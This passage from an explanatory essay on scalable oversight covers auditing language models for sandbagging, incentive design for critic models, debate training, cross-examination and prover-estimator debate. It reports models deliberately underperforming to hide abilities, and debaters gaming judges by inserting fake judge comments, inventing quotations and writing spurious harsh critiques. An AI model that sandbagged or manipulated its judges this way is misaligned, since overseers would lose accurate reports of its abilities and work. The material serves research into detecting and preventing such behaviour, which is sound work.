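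Reading transcripts gave the auditors some reason to suspect Oak, which kept failing to use its tools on the hacking challenges, but the transcripts misled them about other models. Cedar's mistakes looked like those a weaker model would ordinarily make, while the honest models' habits looked suspicious. For example, Yew repeated commands that had already failed, which the auditors found suspicious because they expected a larger model to do better. Yew was actually a copy of their own trusted model, padded with layers that did nothing so that it looked larger.

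The auditors based most of their phase-one predictions on prompting, which largely misled them. They looked for prompts that raised a model's score, expecting a sandbagging model to improve more than an honest one. But honest models also improved, sometimes when given unrelated text, and different models responded to different prompts.

Probes did point to Cedar, with raised deception scores on many tests. The auditors didn't trust the probes enough to act on the scores, partly because the probes also reacted to Baobab's double negatives. On Oak, the probes failed the auditors' checks, and the auditors set those results aside.

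The method that worked best was training the suspect model repeatedly on one transcript of a stronger model solving a test question. This restored Cedar's full performance. The auditors ran out of time to try it on Oak for hacking challenges, but Taylor and colleagues did so afterwards, and Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. Oak had been holding back only 13 points, so the size of the rise after training does not show how much a model was sandbagging.

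The demonstration had to come from the right kind of task. Training Cedar on one test improved it on most of the others, but training Oak on reasoning or ordinary programming did not improve its hacking. Training models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't help in either case. If a code reviewer holds back only on payments, a demonstration on the printing module might well not improve its payments reviews.

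Training also produced false alarms by raising the scores of honest models. Baobab gained 10 points on science questions, and the trusted model improved on some reasoning tasks. Several honest models became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe because their opponent always played the same way, so they could copy the winning moves from the demonstration. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging is easier than proving that it happened.

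The contest had only two sandbaggers, both built from the same base model, so it can't provide reliable detection rates. The red team had also directly trained them to underperform. A model that has to reason about when to hold back might give itself away in its chain of thought or resist the training that worked here.

### Newer detection methods

Researchers tried several other signs of low effort in 2026. One comes from tests used to detect people feigning memory loss. A tester shows the model 40 pairs of code samples, with one flawed sample in each pair, and asks which is flawed. A model that can't tell should get about 20 right. It would get 10 or fewer only about once in 900 tries, so a score that low suggests it knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) looked for this in small models that were underperforming on purpose and found that they favoured certain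 answer positions instead. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), one such model chose option E or F for 58% of its answers. A tester should therefore shuffle the options and check whether the model favours certain positions, as well as looking for a low score.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) uses a statistic from educational testing that flags unlikely patterns of answers, such as missing easy questions while getting hard ones right. At a threshold that falsely flagged 10% of 171 genuine models, the statistic caught 28 of 31 runs in which a model underperformed selectively, but only 11 of 31 in which it underperformed uniformly. A model that does somewhat worse at everything looks much like a weaker model, as Cedar did to the auditors.

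Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, switched off selected attention heads, the components of a model that carry information between different parts of a text. In four models, this recovered more of the hidden performance than switching off random heads did on average, and it lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points. But the researchers chose the heads by comparing each model's activations when it was trying with those when it was underperforming, which would be difficult for an auditor who doesn't know when a model is trying.

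### An order for testing effort and ability

The overseer should begin with tests that take little effort and leave the model unchanged, since a small budget or poor coverage can explain most unreported flaws without any sandbagging. Suppose the model has again reported nothing in the payments module, where the tester has planted some easy flaws and some hard ones.

1. Check the computer's log to see where the model looked. If it never tested the payments code, order a file-by-file search. If that search finds flaws 5 to 8, they were findable and the first report was missing them for lack of searching. This doesn't reveal why the model hadn't looked.
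2. Increase the number of runs and plot the discovery curve. If new flaws keep appearing, the earlier budget was too small. A flat curve means that the remaining flaws are beyond this way of searching, or that the model is avoiding them.
3. Look for uneven performance. Missing easy payments flaws while finding hard ones elsewhere suggests selective effort, though the model may simply know little about payments. Rewording the request can help to separate the two. One of Cooney and colleagues' trained models did badly on maths questions in English but normally in other languages, which rules out a lack of mathematical ability. A trusted weaker model offers another comparison, but losing to it proves little. The auditors' small trusted model scored 97% at tic-tac-toe, better than some larger honest models.
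4. Point to a planted flaw and ask about it. If the model recognises it, the model can check for that kind of flaw, and the problem lies in its searching or reporting. If it doesn't, it may lack the ability or may be withholding the answer.
5. Train a copy of the model on one good review of similar payments code, and do the same with a trusted model. If recall on fresh planted flaws jumps only in the suspect model, it probably had the ability already. Similar gains in both suggest that the review taught them something. If neither improves, inability becomes more likely, provided the review was a good example of the task.

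Even a large jump in the fifth test doesn't prove sandbagging, because an honest model may also have abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out. The overseer can still use the trained copy to search the payments module again without knowing whether the original model was sandbagging. If nobody can write a good example review, she could instead use reinforcement learning to reward successful searches, but this won't work if the model never searches well during training, because there will be no successes to reward.

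## Rewarding the search for flaws: critique training and debate

Tests can show that a model is able to find flaws 5 to 8, but the overseer also wants it to look for them in ordinary reviews. A reporting requirement gives the model no reason to look, and if each admission lowers its score, it does better by noticing as little as possible.

Economists have studied the same problem in sellers who can test their products. If disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect that a seller who publishes no test result is hiding a bad one, so the seller does better to test and publish. If the law requires sellers to disclose every result, silence may just mean that the seller never ran a test, so buyers have less reason to suspect a bad result. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) reached the paradoxical conclusion that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure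 is mandatory. *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) still concluded that requiring sellers to disclose is socially desirable, although buyers may need the freedom to keep silent if they are to seek out useful information. But *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017) found that this requirement no longer gives the best outcome when owners know more about their assets than buyers do before either investigates. A model reviewing its own work may be in that position, since it may know which parts it rushed.

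### When searching pays

A designer can reward the search itself by paying a critic for the flaws it finds. Let $c$ be what a search costs the critic, $p$ the chance that it finds a real flaw, $q$ the chance that the judge credits that flaw, and $v$ the reward for a credited flaw. A critic that doesn't search and reports nothing earns zero. One that searches earns $pqv - c$ on average, so searching pays when

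$$pqv > c.$$

With $v = 1$, $c = 0.05$ and $p = 0.3$, a search earns the critic 0.27 on average if the judge credits 90% of real flaws ($q = 0.9$), more than five times $c$. If the judge credits only 10%, a search earns 0.03, which is less than $c$, so the critic loses by searching even though it is just as able to find flaws. The critic loses by searching whenever $q$ is below one in six.

The critic could also make up a flaw, which takes almost no effort. Let $r$ be the chance that the judge accepts an invented flaw. At $q = 0.9$, an honest search earns a net reward of $0.27 - 0.05 = 0.22$, so inventing a flaw earns more than searching once $r$ exceeds 0.22.

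A critic doesn't have to choose between the two, however. It can search first and invent a flaw only if it finds nothing. This beats inventing one straight away when

$$p(q - r)v > c,$$

which in the example holds until $r$ reaches about 0.73. So a judge that accepts half of all inventions would still get a critic that searches, but in the 70% of reviews where the search found nothing, the critic would report an invented flaw.

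To discourage this, the designer can fine the critic an amount $f$ for every claim the judge rejects. Inventing no longer pays once $f$ is above $rv/(1-r)$. But the judge sometimes rejects real flaws too, so the fine also lowers the average reward for reporting one. At the smallest fine that deters invention, a real flaw earns

$$qv - (1-q)f = v\,\frac{q-r}{1-r}.$$

This has the same form as the earlier correction for guessing. With $q = 0.9$ and $r = 0.5$, the fine is 1 and a real flaw earns 0.8, so searching is worthwhile. With $q = 0.5$ and $r = 0.45$, a real flaw earns only 0.09, and a search with a 30% chance of success isn't worth the effort. Doubling both the reward and the fine would make it worthwhile in theory, but the critic would be learning from a judge who accepts real and invented flaws at nearly the same rate.

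Some training runs do not penalize private reasoning, which makes $c$ close to zero. Even then, rewards cannot reinforce a kind of search that the critic never tries.

### Training a critic

Contractors planted bugs and ranked critiques for McAleese and colleagues' bug-finding critic. They could easily see whether a critique named a bug they had planted, so $q$ should have been high for those bugs. Claims about other bugs were harder for them to judge, which may be one reason the critic also reported bugs that didn't exist.

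Training is harder when the judge doesn't know the flaw in advance. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, studied this case using competition-style maths problems. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model acts as the judge. The critic assessed another model's solutions, with no errors planted in them. The researchers used the known correct answers to train the critic in two ways. One rewarded it for correctly judging whether a solution's final answer was right. The other rewarded it for convincing a weaker judge model of the correct verdict.

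The critic learned to tell right answers from wrong ones reasonably well, but it was slow to learn to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or may have changed its verdict too rarely. The critic could identify wrong solutions well enough, so the weak point in this experiment was $q$ rather than $p$.

Human judges can be stubborn as well. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, had freelancers check a model's answers to questions about law, surgery and Lojban. After doing their own online research, participants became more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones. Some also received questions written by the same model to guide their research, but this gave no overall advantage. No critic told them what was wrong, so the experiment doesn't measure $q$ directly, but it suggests that a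 critic may have to overcome the judge's trust in the original answer.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied what makes a judge benefit from criticism. A strong model answered a programming task or a logic puzzle, and a second copy of the model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed with the answer. A weaker judge saw the whole problem and decided whether the answer was correct. They compared this with consultancy, in which one model argues for its answer and the judge hears no critic. They scored judges by averaging the F1 scores for spotting correct and incorrect answers.

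| Strong model | Judge | Task | Change in score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | code | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | logic | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | logic | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | code | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 points (not significant) |

In the first three pairings, the share of wrong answers that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. The judges rejected correct answers about as often as before, so they weren't just agreeing with every complaint. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Those judges also checked the work much less often once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise its disagreement as if it were testimony. Elasky and colleagues suggest that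 debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims, but they caution that five pairings can't establish a general rule. Their follow-up post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), adds a mathematics setting and reports gains only for judges above a certain level of capability.

Developers can also train the model that receives a critique to be harder to fool. *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (2025) trains a solver with both helpful and misleading critics. Training reinforces the solver's attempts when it answers correctly at first, keeps a correct solution despite a misleading critique, or uses a helpful critique to fix a wrong solution. A judge trained similarly might accept fewer invented flaws without dismissing real ones.

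For many programming bugs, the designer can require the critic to supply an input that makes the program fail, then run the program on that input instead of relying on the judge's opinion. For flaw 4, a 100-row table for which the program prints only 99 rows would be enough. If the test checks the right behaviour, $q$ is close to 1 and $r$ is close to 0. This doesn't work for faults in the program's overall design that no single input exposes, so the critic would still need to persuade someone that those faults exist.

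### What debate adds

In debate, the model whose work is under review also has a reason to search for flaws. In the version that Kenton and colleagues trained, a solver writes a solution, a critic attacks it, and a judge model votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. Each side earns the share of votes it wins, so every vote for the critic lowers the solver's reward. If six votes favour the solver, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25.

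Suppose the solver is about to submit the ten-flaw program and claim that it works. If the critic has a 30% chance of finding flaw 5 and the judge would credit it 90% of the time, the solver loses 0.27 of the reward on average by leaving the flaw in place. It does better to find and repair the flaw first, as long as the extra work reduces its reward by less than that. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes an idealised version in which both players already know exactly how the judge checks arguments. A first debater that plays optimally in this version always proposes the true answer, with arguments that its opponent can't refute.

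This rewards the solver for repairing flaws before submission, not for telling the judge about them. The critic also has little reason to find every flaw, since one serious flaw is enough to win. A critic that had won with flaw 5 would gain nothing by searching for flaws 6 to 8. In one prompt, Kenton and colleagues even told the critic to give the single error that changes the final answer and leave out minor issues. A designer who wants a full list has to reward each additional flaw, or keep running debates about whether the list is complete.

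The threat of exposure also depends on the opponent knowing roughly what the speaker knows. Irving argues in online comments that a speaker shouldn't be able to hide things from a similar opponent that can see its thoughts or the context it worked from. He expects a speaker that is much stronger than its opponent, or very different from it, to find arguments the opponent can't defend against.

Suppose the solver learned of flaw 4 from a test it ran. An identical model that can read the test log will probably notice the flaw too. Without the log, it would have to repeat the test or find the flaw some other way. Kenton and colleagues' debaters shared weights and saw the same maths question, but each reasoned in private, so their set-up met only part of Irving's condition. Shared knowledge isn't always enough, because an obfuscated argument may contain a flaw that neither debater can locate.

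### Cross-examination

A debater can avoid being caught by being vague. Suppose the program's defender says that the payments module checks every amount. When the critic shows that it doesn't check refunds, the defender replies that a refund isn't a payment. If the critic had raised a different problem, the defender might have found it convenient to count refunds as payments.

Cross-examination is a rule that lets the critic question a copy of the defender as it was when it made the claim. The copy doesn't have the later debate in its context, so it can't choose whichever meaning of the claim turns out to help. Its answers then bind the defender. This is possible because a developer can restart a language model from any earlier point in the transcript, which nobody can do with a human debater.

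In the payments example, the critic would ask the copy whether "every amount" includes refunds. If the copy says yes, the critic can refute the claim by running a refund that the module fails to check. If it says no, the defender has conceded that its claim doesn't cover refunds, so the critic knows where to search next. The critic can also ask several copies the same question. If their answers conflict, the original claim probably had no settled meaning.

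The critic could also ask which tests the defender ran on the payments module. To lie, the defender would have to commit to an answer before knowing what the critic can prove, which puts pressure on it to admit what it knows. This questioning won't reveal flaws 5 to 8 if the defender never noticed them, although learning that nobody tested refunds may help the critic find them.

Some experiments have let the judge ask the questions instead, with discouraging results. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found that truthful advisers had less of an advantage when the judge questioned a single adviser than when the judge heard no advice. They think the exchange made the judge easier to manipulate. Elasky and colleagues let a judge ask questions between rounds and saw no significant effect on accuracy.

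In their *Confirmation Bias* paper, Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed conversations in which people questioned a model about factual topics. People who reached the right answer took 4.5 turns on average, compared with 5.6 for those who got it wrong. The extra turns may not have caused the mistakes, since harder questions could have led to both. None of these experiments tested cross-examination itself, in which a critic questions an earlier copy of its opponent. But they are a reason to have an able critic, rather than the judge, ask the questions.

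### What debaters learn in training

In their main experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained one model to play both solver and critic, with a smaller model as the judge. They used the correct answers to the maths problems only to measure progress. For comparison, they trained one solver with the same judge but no critic, and another that they rewarded directly for correct answers.

The solver without a critic learned to exploit the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. For example, it inserted comments that seemed to come from the judge or an opponent. 30% of the way through training, it did this in about 90% of its solutions. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

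With a critic, the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with rewards for correct answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the latter two. This two-point improvement is small, and Kenton and colleagues note that their statistics overstate confidence in it. They consider it more important that accuracy didn't collapse, because a developer without the correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

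The critic's own behaviour was less encouraging. It learned to point out skipped steps and unjustified claims, but it also complained about trivial ambiguities in the question. Its usual prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, which it often did early in training but rarely did by the end, because it earned reward only by winning votes against the solver. In early runs with no word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, so the researchers had to limit its critiques to 50 to 150 words. That limit might also prevent it from explaining a subtle flaw properly.

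In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that they can tolerate a dishonest critic because developers would keep only the solver's first answer when they deploy the system. The critic's job is to put as much pressure on that answer as possible, even by lying. An overseer who wants a list of flaws can't tolerate lies, because she needs the critic's report itself. The 74.7% figure measures the solver's answers, not how many of the critic's complaints were real.

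Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, who also trained debaters on maths problems with a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate there too, but the critic persuaded the judge with spurious critiques. It learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emphatic language. In a four-turn version, it first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. After about 50 training steps, the weak judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more correct solutions. With a stronger judge, accuracy fell more slowly and by less. These results came from a single random seed, so another run might differ.

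An extra turn did help when Kenton and colleagues weakened their own judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic then began to bluff, including by making up quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable and raised the solver's accuracy almost to the level it had reached with the normal judge and no reply.

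| Experiment | Extra turns | Effect on the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues, normal judge | solver replies | no advantage |
| Kenton and colleagues, weakened judge | solver replies | more reliable verdicts |
| Wells and colleagues | solver replies, then critic speaks again | verdicts worsened during training |
| Elasky and colleagues, no training | both sides argue further | no measurable change |
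| Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, no training | four turns instead of two | no significant change |

The contrast between the two training experiments may be due to who spoke last. The solver spoke last in Kenton and colleagues' longer debates, and the critic did in Wells and colleagues'. The experiments also used different models, maths problems and length limits, so a designer would need to run the same debate with each side speaking last to test this explanation.

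### Evidence that the judge can't see

Debate has done better in experiments where the debaters have information that the judge lacks. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a common set-up, in which the debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and the judge hasn't. They argue over a question about the story and can support their claims with quotations that the system verifies. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research and reports that debate beat consultancy when the judge couldn't see the text. When the judge could see everything, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

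Training seems to help here too. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to debate questions about long texts, and model judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. Training a single consultant to persuade the judge didn't make the judge more accurate. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues gave debaters a calculator that the judge didn't have, and debate outperformed every other protocol they tried.

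The search inequality suggests why certified quotations help. The system automatically rejects made-up quotations, which lowers $r$, and genuine ones give the judge something definite to rely on, which raises $q$. The judge can still misread a genuine quotation taken out of context. In code review, where the judge can usually see the whole program, a failing test that the judge can run would serve much the same purpose.

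Part of debate's advantage in these studies comes from a weak baseline. The consultant often has to argue for an answer chosen at random, so half the time it argues for the wrong one. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out that beating this baseline only shows that hearing both sides is better than hearing one side that is wrong half the time.

Carro and colleagues found that debate can help people even without a hidden text. Across five experiments, 507 people judged claims about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. The researchers had about half of the judges start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. In the main debate experiment, judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which wasn't a significant change.

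Model judges gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The debaters had not been trained against any of these judges, so even the gains might disappear once a critic has had thousands of attempts to learn which arguments mislead a judge.

A designer can watch for this by measuring $q$ and $r$ throughout training. She could show the judge a mix of 50 accurate reports of planted flaws and 50 reports of invented flaws. If the judge accepts 40 of the accurate reports and 15 of the invented ones, then $q = 0.8$ and $r = 0.3$. With the fine in place, a search that succeeds 30% of the time then earns about 0.21, well above its cost of 0.05. If the judge later accepts 38 of the 50 invented reports, the same search only breaks even. The invented reports have to come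 from the latest version of the critic, since an old set would not include any tricks the critic has learned since.

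## When neither debater can locate the flaw

A critic that has found a bug can point to it, and the judge can check it. But a model can also be sure that an argument is wrong without being able to say which step is false. The division into known and findable flaws doesn't cover this case, because the model knows that a flaw exists but has no specific one to report.

The number 8,051 gives a small example. If an odd number $n$ is prime, dividing $2^{n-1}$ by $n$ leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing $2^{8050}$ by 8,051 leaves 2,274, so 8,051 is not prime. This proves that it has a factor other than 1 and itself but doesn't show what that factor is.

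Suppose somebody argues that 8,051 is prime because it has no factor from 2 to 30, none from 31 to 60, and none from 61 to 89. But 8,051 isn't prime, and any non-prime number of this size has a factor below 90, so one of the three claims must be false. The third is false because 83 is a factor. For much larger numbers, the remainder test can still quickly show that a number isn't prime, even when nobody can feasibly find a factor. We would then know that a similar argument contains a false claim, but nobody could tell which one it is.

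### Debates about physics problems

*Writeup* describes debates that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, with people standing in for AI models. Two debaters who understood physics argued before a judge who didn't. One defended the right answer to a short, tricky problem and the other defended a wrong one. A typical problem was whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. Their early debates didn't work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on each.

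They then looked for the ways in which dishonest debaters were winning and changed the rules to stop them.

| How the dishonest debater won | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| Dodging questions and steering away from weak points | Debaters list separate claims, and each round examines one disputed claim |
| Making true claims that were misleading together | Debaters can also dispute whether the claims support the answer |
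| Changing what a claim meant later on | Cross-examination, with a teammate who has seen only the earlier rounds in place of a copy |
| Returning to the same question again and again | Choosing the next claim to examine costs a little of the debater's score |
| Overstating confidence | A scoring rule that makes honest probabilities pay best on average |

The last change deals with a flaw in simply choosing the better answer. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, then 98% of the time a debater who puts it at 99.99% will look more accurate than one who honestly says 98%.

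One dishonest strategy still worked after all these changes. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that a dishonest debater could often build a long, plausible argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. Both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong, but neither knew which step was false. As far as the researchers could tell, such arguments were possible for every physics problem they were studying.

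An example from formal logic shows how the false step becomes hard to find. Suppose a debater defends a false claim $F$ by asserting an unrelated proposition $A$ and "if $A$, then $F$". Exactly one of these assertions is false, but nobody can say which without settling whether $A$ is true. To support either assertion, call it $X$, the debater picks a new unrelated proposition $B$ and claims "if $B$, then $X$" and "if that conditional is true, then $X$ is true". When $X$ is true, both claims are true. When $X$ is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on whether $B$ is true. Supporting both original assertions this way gives four claims, only one of them false, and after ten rounds, counting the first pair as round one, there is still only one false claim among 1,024.

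A judge can't dismiss an argument just for being long and intricate, because honest arguments can be too. In the examples Barnes and Christiano published, honest arguments reached about 30 claims with less than half of their structure written out. The debaters disagreed little about any one claim, and the widest gap was roughly 100% confidence against 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim about physics, which is probably too much to expect of a layperson.

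### One false step in a hundred

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, exactly one is false, and neither debater has any idea which. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but can only say that each step has a 99% chance of being true. The dishonest debater says that every step is true.

Suppose an honest argument of the same length has 100 true steps. A dishonest opponent can still say that it contains a mistake somewhere, that the mistake is hard to find, and that each step has a 99% chance of being true, so the judge hears the same two positions in both debates.

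Under the rules used in the physics debates, an argument stood if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it. If the honest debater has to challenge one step and picks at random, the false argument survives 99% of the time. The judge could instead reject any argument that the opponent calls flawed, but then the true argument loses too, because an opponent can easily claim that there must be a mistake somewhere.

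Multiplying the probabilities doesn't help. If each step could fail independently, the whole argument would have a $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, chance of being sound. But the false argument is certain to contain one error, so its chance is 0%, while the true argument's chance is 100%.

The honest debater has already told the judge everything it knows, so a stronger demand for honesty would reveal nothing new. In the reporting requirement's terms, $K$ contains no specific flaw, and $F(b)$ doesn't either, because an earnest search within the budget wouldn't locate one. The model could therefore meet both requirements with an empty list of specific flaws, even though it knows the work is wrong. The designer could ask the model for the probability that the work contains a flaw it can't locate, but the judge would still need a reason to believe the answer.

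The chance of finding the flaw rises only in proportion to the share of the argument checked. If one step in a hundred is false, checking ten at random finds it 10% of the time, and a 95% chance takes 95 checks. Barnes and Christiano point out that if the overseer can check that many steps, both debaters might as well write out their full arguments for an automated checker to read. Debate was supposed to help with arguments too large for this, such as one with a million steps and a single error, where a 95% chance of finding the error takes 950,000 checks.

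A large argument is easier to trust if a few mistakes can't change its conclusion. Suppose a 100-step argument reaches the wrong conclusion only if at least 20 of its steps are false. If the conclusion is wrong, checking ten steps at random would find at least one false step about 90% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can rely on debate only for arguments that are small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few mistakes. They thought many important decisions would depend on arguments that are neither.

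A reader suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the other side's argument looked suspicious. This might work for factoring, since a mathematician can explain why finding a factor is much harder than checking a proof about prime numbers. For that reason, Barnes and Christiano did not expect their factoring example to make debate fail in practice. But a physicist's suspicion may come from a sense, built up over hundreds of problems, that an approach will get messy, and that suspicion is much harder to justify to a layperson.

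### How prover-estimator debate works

In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate, in which the opponent doesn't have to find the false step. One model, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, assigns each a probability. The prover then has to say which of those probabilities are wrong and whether each is too high or too low. If neither model can locate the flaw, the prover can't do this reliably.

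The July 2026 version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* sets out the procedure.

1. The prover says whether the main claim is true.
2. The estimator gives the probability that it is true. A computer draws "true" or "false" with that probability, and the prover earns a small initial reward if the draw matches its answer.
3. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too low, too high or about right, then splits the claim into subclaims.
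4. The estimator gives a probability for every possible combination of true and false subclaims.
5. The computer draws one combination according to those probabilities and works out whether the claim would be true in that case. The prover gains or loses according to how this compares with the estimator's earlier probability.
6. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the claim for the next round. It keeps the probability that the estimator has just given it, and steps 3 to 6 repeat.
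7. When the claims are small enough, the judge rules on the last one, and the prover gains or loses according to how the ruling compares with the estimator's probability.

In steps 5 and 7, the prover's payoff is

$$w\,s\,(z - p),$$

where $p$ is the estimator's earlier probability and $z$ is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. The prover's challenge sets $s$, which is $+1$ for "too low", $-1$ for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The weight $w$ grows every round, so the judge's ruling counts for more than anything before it. Whatever the prover gains, the estimator loses.

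Suppose the prover claims that a program is correct because each of its four modules is correct. One module has a bug, and both models can tell this from experience with similar programs, but they can't tell which module it is. There is only one split, and the designer has set the initial reward at $1/16$, the weight in step 5 at $1/4$, and the weight of the judge's ruling at 1.

The estimator gives the main claim a probability of 0. It gives a probability of $1/4$ to each of the four combinations in which exactly one module is wrong, and 0 to all the others. Under these estimates, a flaw certainly exists but is equally likely to be in any of the four modules, so each module has a 75% chance of being correct.

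The prover gets no initial reward, because it said "true" and the draw is always "false". It earns nothing in step 5 either, because the program is faulty in every combination the computer can draw, which agrees with the estimator's earlier probability. It then picks a module and says that 75% is too low. Three times out of four, the module is correct and the prover gains 0.25. Otherwise it has picked the faulty one and loses 0.75. On average it earns

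$$\tfrac{3}{4}(0.25) - \tfrac{1}{4}(0.75) = 0.$$

Saying "too high" also earns zero on average. If the prover had admitted at the start that the program was faulty, it would have earned $1/16$.

A prover that knew which module was faulty could pick it, say "too high", and gain 0.75 every time. The estimator can prevent this only if it can work out whatever the prover can, so Irving wants both to be the same model or very similar ones.

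The payoffs also protect an honest prover. If all four modules are correct and the estimator agrees, the prover gains $1/16$. If the estimator falsely repeats the probabilities from the faulty program, the prover picks any module, says "too low", and gains 0.25, so the estimator loses four times as much by lying as by telling the truth.

The estimator's report is a poor substitute for a list of flaws, because it gives the judge a reason not to release the program but doesn't identify what the programmer should repair. The prover can respond by making its work easier to check. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) compares an obfuscated argument to a pull request that puts everything into one giant function, which probably has many bugs that neither its author nor its reviewer can find. If the prover breaks up the function and supplies good tests, the estimator has better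 grounds for assigning high probabilities.

### The theorem and its assumptions

The guarantee has two halves. Let $d$ be the number of times the debate splits a claim, and let $\rho$ measure how sensitive the argument is to small errors. An honest prover with a suitable argument can earn an average of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, whatever the estimator does. And for any strategy the prover might use, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average payoff to

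$$\frac{\text{share of questions the prover answers correctly}}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is a margin of error that shrinks as the estimator uses more computation. In the example, $d = 1$ and $\rho = 4$, so an honest prover earns at least 0.0625. A prover that is right 80% of the time can be held to $0.05 + \eta$. Honesty pays better as long as $\eta$ is below 0.0125.

From this, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* derives a result about equilibria in which the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator then adapts to it. If the assumptions hold on nearly every question, the prover answers correctly more than $1 - 5\varepsilon$ of the time in every such equilibrium. This condition is demanding, since an accuracy above 95% in the four-module example requires each of the two main assumptions to fail on at most one question in 1,600. The paper recommends updating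 the estimator several times for each update to the prover to get close to this equilibrium in training.

One of those assumptions is that the prover can correctly answer every subclaim that might come up. A model doesn't meet this condition if it recognises a correct translation by instinct but can't answer smaller questions about why it is correct. Irving explains in the comments on the post that without this assumption, mathematical tricks could make almost any argument look well supported, but only by using subclaims that the prover couldn't answer.

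The other assumption is stability. Suppose the estimator's probability for each subclaim is wrong by at most $\epsilon$. The argument is $\rho$-stable if

$$\text{chance that the conclusion changes} \le \rho\,\epsilon.$$

For the program, $\rho = 4$, because a 25% doubt about each of the four modules is enough to make the whole program certain to fail. A 100-step argument that needs every step has $\rho = 100$, since a 1% doubt about each step can do the same.

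Arguments that combine many pieces of evidence can be much more stable. The paper's example is a claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do. If eight of 12 studies support the drug, two of the eight would have to be wrong for the claim to be false. If two are wrong and every pair is equally likely to be the wrong pair, each study has a 25% chance of being wrong, so $\rho$ is 4 here as well.

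The next table gives the prover's average payoff. In every row, the prover's claim is true and the designer has set the payoffs for $\rho = 4$ and a single split.

| Support for the claim | Estimator agrees | Estimator falsely denies it |
|---|---|---|
| Four modules, all of which must be correct | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| 12 studies, eight of them favourable | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| 100 steps, all of which must be correct | 0.0625 | 0.01 |

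For the 100-step argument, the estimator does better by lying. It expresses a small doubt about every step, and the prover can win back only 0.01 by showing that one step is true. Training would therefore teach the estimator to reject this correct argument.

The designer could set $\rho$ to 100. The estimator would then do better by agreeing, but an honest prover's guaranteed payoff would fall to 0.0001. Dividing the argument into ten groups of ten steps gives $\rho = 10$ at each of two levels, and a payoff of only 0.001. Any split into $q$ subclaims is stable with $\rho = q$, because the conclusion can change only if at least one subclaim does. The protocol is useful when $\rho$ is much smaller than $q$.

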